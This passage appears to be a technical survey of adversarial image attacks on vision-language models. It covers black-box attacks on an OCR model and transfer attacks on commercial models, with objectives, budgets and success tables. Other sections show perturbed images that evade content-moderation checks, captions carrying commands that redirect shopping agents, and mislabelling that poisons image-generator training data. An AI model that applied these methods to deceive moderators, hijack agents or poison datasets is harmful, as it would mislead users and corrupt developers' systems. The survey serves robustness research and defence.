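Sun and colleagues' August 2026 attack on DeepSeek-OCR uses only the text that the model returns. Its loss is based on the similarity ratio from the penicillin example. To garble a page, the attack minimises the ratio between the new transcription and the clean one. For a targeted rewrite, it minimises 1 minus the ratio between the new transcription and the attacker's chosen text.

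Without gradients, the attack must find by trial which changes lower the loss. It generates a random pattern covering the whole image and submits two versions of the image, one with a little of the pattern added and one with the same amount subtracted. Suppose the first transcription has a similarity of 0.96 to the clean text and the second 0.99. Adding the pattern changes the transcription more, so this pair of results supports moving the image in that direction. The attack averages the results for q patterns, takes one step and submits the new image to check its progress.

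Each step with q patterns needs 2q + 1 queries, so T steps need (2q + 1)T. The planned settings of 4 patterns and 20 steps need (2 × 4 + 1) × 20 = 180 queries, plus one for the clean page. Testing every pixel value of a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image separately would take 6,291,456 queries per step.

The attack uses the same number of queries for larger images, but the estimate gets worse. Four random patterns cover only a tiny part of a space with more than three million dimensions. Even under ideal conditions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients would typically be about √(4/3,145,728), or 0.001, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Rounding and JPEG compression can also erase a weak pattern, in which case both versions of the image produce the same transcription and the attacker learns nothing from the two queries.

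The results so far are mostly negative. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, none of the nine pages completed in the formal pilot reached the strict threshold of 0.05 for a garbled transcription. The page that sent DeepSeek-OCR into a loop was a demonstration outside the pilot.

Controlled rewriting also failed. The completed runs on Chinese pages left the transcription unchanged. On another demonstration page, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters but never included the requested phrase. Sun and colleagues make no general claim of success. The failures don't establish that DeepSeek-OCR is robust, since 20 steps with such rough estimates is a weak attack.

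### One digit or a whole page

An attacker who wants to garble an invoice can accept any bad transcription, but one who wants to change "Amount due: 1,200" to "Amount due: 7,200" needs the OCR system to replace the 1 with a 7 and transcribe the rest of the text correctly.

In a transcription of 2,000 characters, the original and the target differ in only one character, so their similarity is 0.9995 and the loss for the rewrite starts at 0.0005. One of Sun and colleagues' criteria for a successful rewrite requires the loss to fall to 5% of its starting value, or 0.000025. Only a perfect copy of the target text would meet it. If the model produced the 7 but misread one character elsewhere, the loss would still be 0.0005.

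An attacker who sees only the text also learns almost nothing from the loss. A perturbation might raise the probability of the 7 from 0.1% to 40%, but the transcription stays the same as long as the 1 remains more likely. An attacker with gradients can detect that progress and build on it. Without gradients, garbling the text is easier than changing a single digit because each additional misread word lowers the similarity a little further.

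A false digit must also fit the rest of the document. Song and Shmatikov warn that changing "Tuesday, May 19" to "Thursday, May 18" would create a mismatch between the weekday and the date. A false total may likewise disagree with the prices and tax listed above it, so the attacker might have to change several numbers at once. Success on Donut fell steeply with two answers, which suggests how hard that can be. But if the numbers agree, the transcription looks normal.

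The studies cover different parts of this problem, and each defines success differently:

| Study | Access | What a person can see | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov | Full | Slight noise on the chosen words | Chosen words | 79% to 97% |
| Chen and Xu | Full | A watermark or thicker letter edges | One chosen character | 53% to 87% |
| Chen, Sun and Xu | Full | A grey or coloured watermark | Chosen letters or words | 100% |
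| Pintore and colleagues | Full, with the question known | Noise on the page or a noisy square | A stock answer | Below 20% to nearly 100% |
| Han and colleagues | Full access to the encoder | A repeated watermark | Any wrong answer | 72% and 97% |
| Sun and colleagues | Returned text only | Not tested with viewers | A garbled page | 0 of 9 pages |
| Sun and colleagues | Returned text only | Not tested with viewers | Chosen text | Not achieved |

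Only the three attacks on line recognisers changed a chosen word or character and left the surrounding text correct. An attacker with full access may well be able to do the same to a modern end-to-end reader, since Wang, Wang and colleagues made general-purpose VLMs output chosen sentences. However, a page transcription is far longer than those sentences, and the attack would have to keep almost all of it unchanged.

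## Experiments on commercial models the attacker cannot inspect

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their VLMs without publishing the weights. Most researchers who attack these models therefore compute the perturbation on open image encoders and rely on it transferring to the commercial model. In one of the best published results, Nie and colleagues reported in September 2026 that their method, O-Attack, made ten commercial models describe the gist of a chosen picture in 77.1% of attempts on average.

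### The embedding objective

The open encoders usually come from CLIP. The attacker starts with a source image, which a person will see, and picks a target image for the closed model to describe. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings a and b are:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

It is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If f is the open encoder, x the source image and z the target image, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that minimises

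L(δ) = −cos( f(x + δ), f(z) )

Some attacks also use captions. If g is CLIP's text encoder, O-Attack raises the value of

cos( f(x + δ), g(target caption) ) − cos( f(x + δ), g(source caption) )

This pulls the image towards a description of the target and away from a description of the source.

As with the encoder attacks on open models, the attacker can choose a scene but not a sentence.

### How a perturbation carries over

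A perturbation computed on one model transfers to another if it also moves the second model's output in the desired direction. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, relate this transfer to how closely the two models' gradients align.

An attack computed on the "dog" classifier from the first section can also work on a second classifier that agrees with it only slightly. Suppose the second classifier's weights are the same size, but their signs match the first's for only 55% of the pixel values. Changes to the matching 55% raise its score and changes to the other 45% lower it, which leaves a tenth of the full effect. With a perturbation of 1/255, the score rises by 0.59 instead of 5.9, and the probability of "dog" rises from 5% to only 9%. At 8/255 it reaches 86%, and at 16/255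 more than 99%. Real networks are not this simple, but the example suggests why attacks on closed models need larger perturbations than attacks with full access.

Part of any perturbation works only on the surrogate model used to compute it. Yu and colleagues showed this by computing perturbations on ordinary photographs, on random noise and on the average of all images in a dataset, then adding each perturbation to the original photographs. All three kinds misled the surrogate, a version of CLIP. On two models with different designs, the perturbations computed from noise or the average image lost more of their effect than those computed from photographs, but they kept more of it on a closely related CLIP model. Yu and colleagues concluded that these perturbations mostly exploited traits specific to CLIP models. Their attack estimates the surrogate-specific part of the gradient from an image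 with almost no content and subtracts it.

Using several surrogates has a similar purpose. Suppose two candidate perturbations have the following similarities to the target on three encoders:

| Candidate | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 | Encoder 3 | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Candidates A and B have equal means, but A depends heavily on the first encoder. B is therefore more likely to work on a fourth encoder that the attacker has never seen, which is why O-Attack subtracts a variance penalty.

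Random crops prevent a different kind of overfitting. At each step, the attacker cuts out random parts of the image, enlarges them and computes the loss on the enlarged crops. A pattern that works only at one size, or only when it lines up with one encoder's patches, then scores badly. This matters because the attacker doesn't know how the closed model will resize or divide the upload.

Both techniques raised success rates in Nie and colleagues' tests on six commercial models. O-Attack's average success rate was between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two surrogates, 81.4% with three, and 82.2% with four. Using ten crops per step instead of three raised the average from 71.7% to 81.4%, and increased computing time from about 86 to 245 seconds per image on a single RTX 4090 graphics card.

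### Shared representations

The leading explanation for transfer is that encoders trained on similar pictures and captions learn similar representations. If one encoder's embeddings place photographs of markets close together and far from photographs of butterflies, another's probably do too. A perturbation that moves a butterfly photograph's embedding towards those of markets in the first encoder may then do the same in the second. Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which networks learn the same non-robust features, also predicts this kind of transfer.

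Nie and colleagues looked for such similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same set of images. Each network produces a matrix with one row of features per image, shifted so that every column averages zero. For two such matrices X and Y,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements match apart from rotation and scale.

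O-Attack averages over the last 15 visual layers of the largest CLIP model and the last four of the two smaller ones, whereas earlier attacks used only the final layer. This choice is based on a comparison of the last five layers of two CLIP models with those of two open VLMs, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, on 1,000 captioned photographs. Some pairs of layers before the final ones, such as those late in the largest CLIP model and InternVL-3.5, were more alike than the final layers were. Within CLIP, pictures and text also matched across several late layers.

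The improvement from those extra layers supports the explanation, but only indirectly. Nobody outside the companies can measure CKA on a closed model, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that similar CKA values alone would not show that an attack will transfer.

Zhang and colleagues compared which patches of an image matter most to different models. They took the top 20% for each model and divided the number of shared patches by the number that appeared in at least one set. Two random selections would score about 0.11, since they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%. LLaVA and the CLIP-L encoder scored 0.112, which is no better than chance. Agreement rose to 0.223 when they used a caption to find the relevant patches. Models may therefore represent the overall content of a picture in similar ways while relying on different parts of it.

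When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations, they saw contours and object-like shapes related to the target image. Part of the attack may therefore be a faint picture of the target, laid over the source image, that encoders respond to much more strongly than people do.

### From matching one embedding to O-Attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao et al., 2023) presented AttackVLM, which aligns an image's embedding with that of a target. Later attacks followed this approach. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) tested AttackVLM with three CLIP encoders on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reported that it succeeded in at most 4% of cases. A version that refined each image with 800 queries to the closed model did no better.

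In 2025, M-Attack added random crops and a group of CLIP surrogates. FOA-Attack, from the same year, matched the features of individual patches as well as the overall embedding, to include the target's local details.

O-Attack keeps the three CLIP surrogates that both methods use. Besides using the late layers and the variance penalty, it applies dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each surrogate, so the perturbation has to work on a slightly different network at every step. The maximum dropout rate rises during the attack, from 10% to 15% for the largest surrogate.

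Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 source photographs with 1,000 target photographs for the main test and used a perturbation budget of 16/255. A language-model judge compared each commercial model's descriptions of the altered and target images, and a similarity score above 0.5 counted as a success. M-Attack-V2, from early 2026, improves M-Attack and adds a fourth surrogate model.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
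|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 50.1% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 52.2% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 37.6% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 58.1% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
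| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

O-Attack outperformed the 2025 methods by a large margin, but M-Attack-V2 by less than 12 points. Its success rates ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok. On a second group of 14 widely used models, it averaged 81.7%, and its lowest rate was 49.2%, on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite.

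The label "frontier commercial" fits some of the tested models only loosely. The paper describes Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5 as open-weight models, and its list of model identifiers shows that the Gemini model was a small, fast version. It is unclear which Grok model was tested, because Grok 4.3 appears in the results but Grok 4.1 Fast appears in the list. These details don't weaken the main finding much, since the average for the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models alone is 81.4%.

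Chance matches between source and target also seem to contribute little, since two older methods in the same test, AnyAttack and Chain of Attack, averaged 2.1% and 0.6%. Those failed attacks would have scored higher if the judge often accepted an accurate description of the source image as a match for the target.

### The gist of a picture

The judge is instructed to ignore fine details. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means that two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave things out. The success rate therefore measures control over the main subject much more than control over other details.

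In one example, Nie and colleagues perturbed a picture of a toy fire engine towards one of geese on water, and most models described ducks or geese next to a colourful dock or boat. In another, they perturbed a picture of a motorboat towards one of sheep in a field. GPT-5.4 described three sheep peeking out of a trailer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 described sheep in a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top. Both descriptions included the target animal but were still influenced by the source image.

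Qwen 3.5 also described the sheep picture as surreal and digitally manipulated, and Gemini described the geese picture as a "surreal, composite image". A person reading these captions might become suspicious, but an automated system that reads only the first noun would miss the warning.

Keyword scores confirm that the attacker has only coarse control over the output. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* introduces an attack called VISTA and scores it using three keywords per target image. Under the stronger version of VISTA, GPT-5's description matched at least one keyword for 91% of images, but all three for only 22%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 78% and 13%.

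The judge seems to agree with people, at least about the gist. Three people independently checked 300 of VISTA's results without seeing the judge's verdicts. By majority vote, they counted 77.7% as successes, while the judge counted 79.3%, and the two verdicts matched on 93.7% of the images. This check used a threshold of 0.3, which is more lenient than O-Attack's.

### Smaller budgets

Both versions of VISTA cover parts of the source image with grey squares and query a model about the rest to find which regions affect its answers. They then allow larger changes in those regions. VISTA-Proxy queries only an open model, Qwen3-VL. VISTA-Victim queries the closed model under attack, with three prompts for each of 40 masks and one for the intact image. These 121 queries cost between $0.15 and $0.21 per image. Both versions compute the perturbation on eight open encoders.

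The following table gives success rates by budget. The two studies used different thresholds, so the O-Attack and VISTA columns are not directly comparable.

| Budget | O-Attack, six-model average | O-Attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA-Victim, GPT-5 | VISTA-Victim, Gemini 3.5 Flash | VISTA-Victim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | not tested | not tested | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 47.7% | 40% | 82% | 46% | 5% |
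| 12/255 | 67.3% | 63% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 16/255 | 81.4% | 81.6% | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The highest rates come from the budget that makes changes easiest to see. In the face study described earlier, viewers who could compare the image with the original usually found the change at 16/255. Neither attack study tested budgets below 4/255, so neither shows that an attacker can redirect a closed model with changes as small as those that worked on OpenFlamingo.

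At 8/255, a budget small enough that many people would overlook the change in a textured photograph, O-Attack still succeeds in nearly half of cases. Its rates vary from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5. All the rates are whole numbers, which suggests that Nie and colleagues used about 100 images per model. If so, each rate could be off by about 10 points through chance alone.

An attack is easier when any wrong description will do. Zhang and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on commercial models, using three CLIP surrogates and an average budget of 8/255. The judge rejected the new captions for 81.7% of images on GPT-5.4, 80.0% on GPT-4o and 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. By comparison, O-Attack made GPT-5.4 describe a chosen target in 52% of cases at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the judge rejected these models' captions of unaltered images, so some of these rejections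 probably reflect ordinary mistakes.

### Conflicting results for the same model

A published success rate does not reliably predict how an attack will perform against a new model. The paper that introduced M-Attack reports a success rate above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but Nie and colleagues, using a stricter threshold, measured 29.1% on GPT-5.4. The newer model and the threshold may both contribute to the drop. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, which uses a threshold of 0.3, reports 96% for M-Attack on GPT-5.

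The two studies disagree even about the same model. Both ran the 2025 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 16/255:

| Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nie and colleagues (threshold 0.5) | *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (threshold 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 42.8% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 50.2% | 20% |

The difference in thresholds does not explain the gap, because the more lenient threshold should have produced the higher rates. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, because the second study's 95% confidence interval for M-Attack runs only from 4.8% to 16.2%. The gap appears only at the larger budget, since both studies report 4% for M-Attack at 8/255. Neither paper establishes the cause. The second study shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have affected how Claude processed it, and the model's provider may also have changed something between the tests.

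This also makes O-Attack and VISTA hard to rank, and neither group tested the other's attack. At a threshold of 0.5, VISTA-Victim's rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 70% to 31%, far below O-Attack's 81.6%. But M-Attack also did much worse in the VISTA study, so different test conditions may explain the gap.

VISTA's results suggest why attacks transfer poorly to some models. When the researchers removed the step that locates important regions, the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70% to 19%, while on GPT-5 it fell only from 97% to 91%. Claude may depend on parts of the image that the open encoders treat as unimportant.

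O-Attack may succeed somewhat less often on untested models than its reported rates suggest. Nie and colleagues compared several dropout settings on six of the ten commercial models, and their main results use the setting that did best on those six. On GPT-5.5, which was not among the ten, O-Attack succeeded in 64% of cases when the model answered without reasoning.

### Other prompts and more reasoning

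VISTA-Proxy attacks the embedding, so it doesn't depend on a particular question. Across four wordings of the request for a description, its success rate varied by at most 3 points on any model, whereas the manipulation attack on open models often failed when the question changed.

Nie and colleagues also asked six commercial models specific questions about altered images. The average accuracy score fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% after O-Attack. The models' answers missed much of the source image's content, including details that a general description might leave out.

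To evade content moderation, an attacker only needs to make the model get the gist of a picture wrong. In another test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide whether pictures were unsafe. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures they flagged from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models often justified a "safe" verdict with a harmless description, such as people walking near a wall when the picture showed a violent scene.

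Nie and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 over five levels, from none to extra high, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently protect the models from attacks. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort. If these figures also come from about 100 images, the 6-point difference could be chance. They are better evidence that reasoning didn't help than that it made the attack more successful.

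In the VISTA study, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 64% in normal use and 60% with extended thinking. The average similarity to the target's description fell much further, from 0.50 to 0.27, though the two averages may come from different images. If they are comparable, many attacks on the model with extended thinking must have barely cleared the 0.3 threshold for success, and the change in success rate understates how much extended thinking weakened the attack.

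Reasoning should have a limited effect because the language model works from the embedding it receives, and a longer chain of thought can't recover details that the encoder has lost. The model can only detect inconsistencies in what remains, such as a boat on top of a truck full of sheep.

### From the laboratory to actual use

Most of these experiments sent images through APIs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* also describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which 100 VISTA-Proxy images were uploaded by hand to the public websites of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It reports a success rate of 92%, so the images survived whatever processing those websites apply. The rate is probably inflated, because the researchers selected which images to upload, and the same attack averaged 79.3% in the main test.

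O-Attack takes about four minutes per image on a consumer graphics card, uses surrogate models that are free to download, and requires no queries to the closed model beforehand, so the resources needed are unlikely to deter attackers. Anyone who relies on a commercial captioner for untrusted images, including developers who use one to label training data, is potentially exposed.

None of the four studies documents anyone outside research using such an image against a commercial model. This is little evidence either way, because papers about attack methods don't normally cover such cases. They are more likely to appear in incident databases, developers' system cards or MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Even there, a successful attack could easily go unrecorded, because the caption reads normally and the victim may never compare it with the picture.

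## What false captions do to agents and training data

Captions often go to another program before any person sees them. A shopping agent may use a caption to decide which product to buy, and developers may train an image generator on millions of captions. Two research groups, each with a lead author named Wu, have studied how false captions affect complete systems of these kinds.

### A shopping agent with a separate captioner

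A web agent uses a language model to read web pages and click, type or buy on a user's behalf. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) attacked agents in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, an online shop and a forum. At every step, the agent's main model receives a screenshot and the text of the page. In one common design, a small open captioner adds a description of each image to that text.

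The attacker is an ordinary seller or forum user who can change each pixel value by up to 16 levels in one image in their own listing or post. They also have the captioner's weights, which is plausible because agents often run such components on the user's side, with models that anyone can download. The altered image fills less than 5% of the screenshot.

The researchers wrote 200 attack tasks by hand. They started from tasks that an agent could already complete, picked an image or text the agent came across, and chose a different outcome for the attacker to aim for. A script checks whether that outcome occurred. The agent starts on the page that contains the altered image, so the success rates don't account for the chance that a real shopper's agent never opens that page.

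In some tasks, the attacker wants the agent to believe something false, such as a wrong colour, price or seller. In others, the attacker wants to change the agent's goal so that it puts an item in the basket, for example, or posts a comment. As in the attacks on open captioners, the perturbation raises the probability of a caption the attacker has chosen. When the attacker wants to change the agent's goal, that caption contains commands.

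| Main model | False belief | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 11% |

In 11 of the 12 examples in the paper, the captioner's output matched the attacker's chosen text exactly, even when that text was a long command unlike any ordinary caption. Some of the false-belief captions also went beyond description. One called a jet ski the cheapest item on the page and included an instruction to ignore the listed price of $3,500. The 75% rate therefore includes captions that do more than misdescribe a picture.

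GPT-4o resisted attempts to change its goals much better than attempts to give it false beliefs. Wu, Shah and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted content. That would explain the difference, because a sentence like "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass" contains no instruction.

The version published in 2025 gives one rate per model for both kinds of goal, 67% for GPT-4V and 31% for GPT-4o. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current agents would fail. A newer main model may rely less on the captioner, but it doesn't make the captioner harder to fool.

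### Able to see the picture, misled by the caption

The agent's main model, GPT-4V, also had the screenshot, so it could in principle have detected that the caption was wrong. When prompted to caption the altered images itself, GPT-4V described them correctly in 95% of cases, but as part of the agent it followed the false captions most of the time.

This suggests that the model relied too heavily on text, although the comparison isn't quite fair. GPT-4V wrote its correct captions when given the image by itself, but the agent received the image as a small part of a crowded page and may have missed the relevant detail.

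The defence trials with GPT-4o make over-reliance a more likely explanation. The researchers added a prompt telling the model to trust the images over their descriptions when the two disagreed, but the attack worked as often as before. A stricter prompt, which told the model to stop as soon as it noticed a disagreement, didn't help. When GPT-4o paraphrased the page text first, the attack's success rate fell only from 31% to 27.5%.

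The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero when the researchers passed each image to GPT-4o separately, asked for a caption and replaced any text that conflicted with it. GPT-4o could evidently recognise the pictures, but it didn't reliably compare them with the captions unless the software forced it to. The check requires many model calls, because each image needs its own and 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

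Dropping the captions would also remove this weakness, but GPT-4V completed 82% of the ordinary tasks with captions and 60% without them.

### When the main model writes its own captions

A perturbation computed on the small captioner has little effect if the agent doesn't use that captioner. When GPT-4V wrote the captions itself, the same attack caused the intended error in only about 5% of cases.

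Wu, Shah and colleagues then switched to an embedding attack that used four open CLIP encoders as surrogates. The attacker didn't need access to any part of the agent. Against the self-captioning agent, this attack succeeded in 43% of cases, again counting only false beliefs. Optimising the image at a width of 180 pixels was essential, probably because a smaller image leaves less room for patterns that work only on the surrogates.

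Without any captions, the attack's success rate on GPT-4V fell to 21%. Writing captions made the agent easier to mislead because the model examined the altered image in isolation and then passed on its mistake as text. The 2025 version reports the same pattern with GPT-4o. The encoder attack made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions false and reached the attacker's goal in 19% of tasks, compared with 10% when the agent used no captions.

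To find out why the attack weakens on a full page, the researchers placed one altered image and three ordinary ones on a blank background. They asked the model to pick the image that matched the false description, with and without other text about the original images.

| Image width / background width (pixels) | Share of the area, if both are square | Success without other text | Success with other text |
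|---|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 0.4% | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 1.6% | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 6.3% | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 25% | 55% | 38% |

The attack worked better with larger images and when no other text was present. Relative size can't fully explain the results, because with other text present, the 256-pixel image on the large background did better than the 128-pixel image on the small one. The number of pixels in the image also seems to matter. The researchers suggest that mobile apps may be more exposed than desktop pages because their pictures fill more of the screen.

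### From a pixel change to a purchase

One user request in the study was for the most recent blue motorcycle priced between $1,000 and $2,000. Suppose that a seller wants to attract such buyers to a red motorcycle listed at $1,800, and that the agent may buy as well as browse:

| Stage | What happens | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The seller posts a perturbed photo of the red motorcycle | The site compresses or resizes the photo before any model sees it |
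| Caption | The captioner writes "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass" | A second, unrelated captioner describes the same photo |
| Page text | The agent's software inserts the caption next to the title and price | The software labels the caption as unverified, or leaves it out |
| Decision | The main model finds a listing that fits the request | The main model looks at the photo separately and confirms the colour |
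| Action | The agent buys the motorcycle | A person looks at the photo before the payment goes through |

Some of these checks are much stronger than others. Labelling the caption as unverified resembles the prompts that failed in the trials, while the separate look at the photo worked. A person would see a red motorcycle at once if the confirmation page showed the photo as well as the agent's summary.

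Wu, Shah and colleagues give each link in such a chain a weight. The weight is the share of runs in which the information passed along that link would lead to the attacker's goal if every later component followed it perfectly. In their example, 80% of captions point to the attacker's goal and the main model follows half of them, so the weight is 0.8 after the captioner and 0.4 after the main model.

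For the attack on the small captioner with GPT-4o, the measured weights were 0.92 and 0.31, so GPT-4o stopped about two-thirds of the false captions. It probably stopped fewer of the plain descriptions. If the captioner failed equally often for both kinds of goal, the 48% rate for false beliefs means GPT-4o acted on about half of those captions. A developer can use the weights to see which link to strengthen first.

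### Checkers that read the same caption

Some agents have an additional component that reviews the main model's work. In a reflexion agent, an evaluator reads the record of an attempt and decides whether it met the user's request. If not, it writes feedback and the agent tries again. In a tree search agent, the main model proposes several actions and a scoring component picks one. Wu, Shah and colleagues gave false captions to the main model, to the checker or to both:

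| Who receives the false caption | Success against the reflexion agent | Success against the tree search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, with no checker in the agent | 31% | 31% |
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Main model and checker | 36% | 38% |
| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

An evaluator with accurate captions blocked some of the attacks. When it received the false caption, it approved more of the attacker's actions, rejected some correct attempts, and wrote feedback that steered the agent towards the attacker's goal. The agent was then worse off than it would have been without an evaluator.

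With 200 tasks, chance could move each rate by about 6 points, so the rise from 31% to 36% is weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because both designs show the same pattern. In the motorcycle example, a checker that reads "blue dirt bike" has no basis for rejecting the purchase. It needs to see the photo itself, and even then an attack on the encoders might make it misread the photo. The researchers expect that attack to succeed at most 38% of the time against the separate-caption check, because it made 38% of GPT-4o's own captions false.

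### Later tests on shopping agents

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) repeated part of this work with two open models. Paredes La Torre built a small online shop and tested agents that had to buy a requested product, such as a sweater. The agents chose their actions from screenshots, without a separate captioner. The experiment used two white-box attacks, PGD and a version of it without a random start, and an attack on four CLIP encoders. Each condition had 630 trials at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

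| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B failed to buy the right product | Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to buy the right product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Iterative attack without a random start | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| CLIP encoders | 66.9% | 15.5% |

The figures in the last three rows are exactly 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so they include ordinary mistakes. The paper calls them attack success rates, even though it defines success as buying the product the attacker chose. Subtracting the errors on clean images leaves an increase in failures of 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen. The encoder attack also had no target, since it only pushed the image away from its original embedding.

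Paredes La Torre concludes that Qwen2.5-VL is much more robust. That holds for the attacks in this experiment, but PGD also did poorly against the same model family in tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, where a better optimiser succeeded 86% of the time. Paredes La Torre's experiment confirms that perturbed product photos can still disrupt shopping agents. Because it used no captions, it can't show whether newer models rely on false captions as much as GPT-4V did.

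*TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) reports 100% success at getting agents to choose a manipulated picture from several, on models including LLaVA-34B and Gemma 3. The method shifts a picture's CLIP embedding towards words like "luxury" and generates a new picture from it with Stable Diffusion. It penalises visible differences but doesn't cap the change to each pixel, so a person may see a somewhat different product photo. The search also stops once the agent picks the new picture as often as it would by choosing at random. Depending on how the study counts a success, the 100% figure could therefore include pictures that agents chose only about that often.

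### False captions as training labels

A false caption causes one bad decision when an agent acts on it, but in a training set it can affect everything the trained model later produces. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) investigates this second risk in image generators, which learn from captioned pictures.

A survey of 13 popular image generators released between 2022 and 2024 found that three had no usable documentation of their training data or captions. Nine of the other ten used pictures from the internet. Every documented generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 learned from VLM-written captions, which describe pictures better than the short texts that websites attach to them. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners. The other six used models with public weights, so an attacker who knows which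 captioner a developer uses could compute perturbations on it directly.

Recaptioning stops the simplest kind of data poisoning. Suppose that an attacker wants a generator to draw statues when users ask for cats:

| Attack | Picture placed online | Caption after recaptioning | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label poison | A statue, with the caption "cat" | "Statue" | None, because the captioner corrects the label |
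| Clean-label poison | A cat, with hidden features of a statue | "Cat" | Strong only if the attacker knows how the generator represents images |
| Adversarial mislabelling | A statue, perturbed to fool the captioner | "Cat" | The same as a dirty label |

Adversarial mislabelling makes the developer's captioner write the false caption. The attacker doesn't need to control any text or know which generator will use the picture. One perturbed picture could affect several generators if their developers use the same captioner.

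### From false captions to a changed generator

The researchers perturbed pictures of one concept, within a budget of 16/255, until their embeddings resembled those of another. They used three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They counted a mislabelling as successful only if the caption named the false concept, left out the real one and was closer in meaning to the target picture than to the original. This test is stricter than many of the judge scores described earlier.

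The attack mislabelled 89% to 93% of the pictures in a collection of detailed photographs, but 71% to 73% in LAION Aesthetics, which has many single objects on plain backgrounds. The researchers think plain backgrounds leave less room for an effective perturbation. The results varied little across five captioning prompts. Smaller perturbation budgets gave captions that matched the target picture less well. At 2/255, the match was about 60% as close as that of the target's own caption, compared with 96% at 16/255.

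They then used the false pairs to train generators. For each of 25 concepts, they put 125 mislabelled pictures into a set of 12,500 pairs and used it to fine-tune (train further) three existing models:

| Generator | Perturbed pictures with captions from CogVLM | Ordinary pictures with captions falsified by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

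The percentages are the share of generated pictures that did not show the requested concept, according to a CLIP classifier. Unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 already scored about 9% by this measure. Pictures counted whether or not they showed the attacker's chosen concept, although the researchers say that they often did.

Perturbed pictures damaged Stable Diffusion 2.1 more than ordinary pictures with the same kind of false label did. The researchers suggest that the perturbation makes the image-label pair harder for the generator to learn, which leads to larger updates in training. The other two generators showed almost no difference, so the effect may be specific to Stable Diffusion 2.1.

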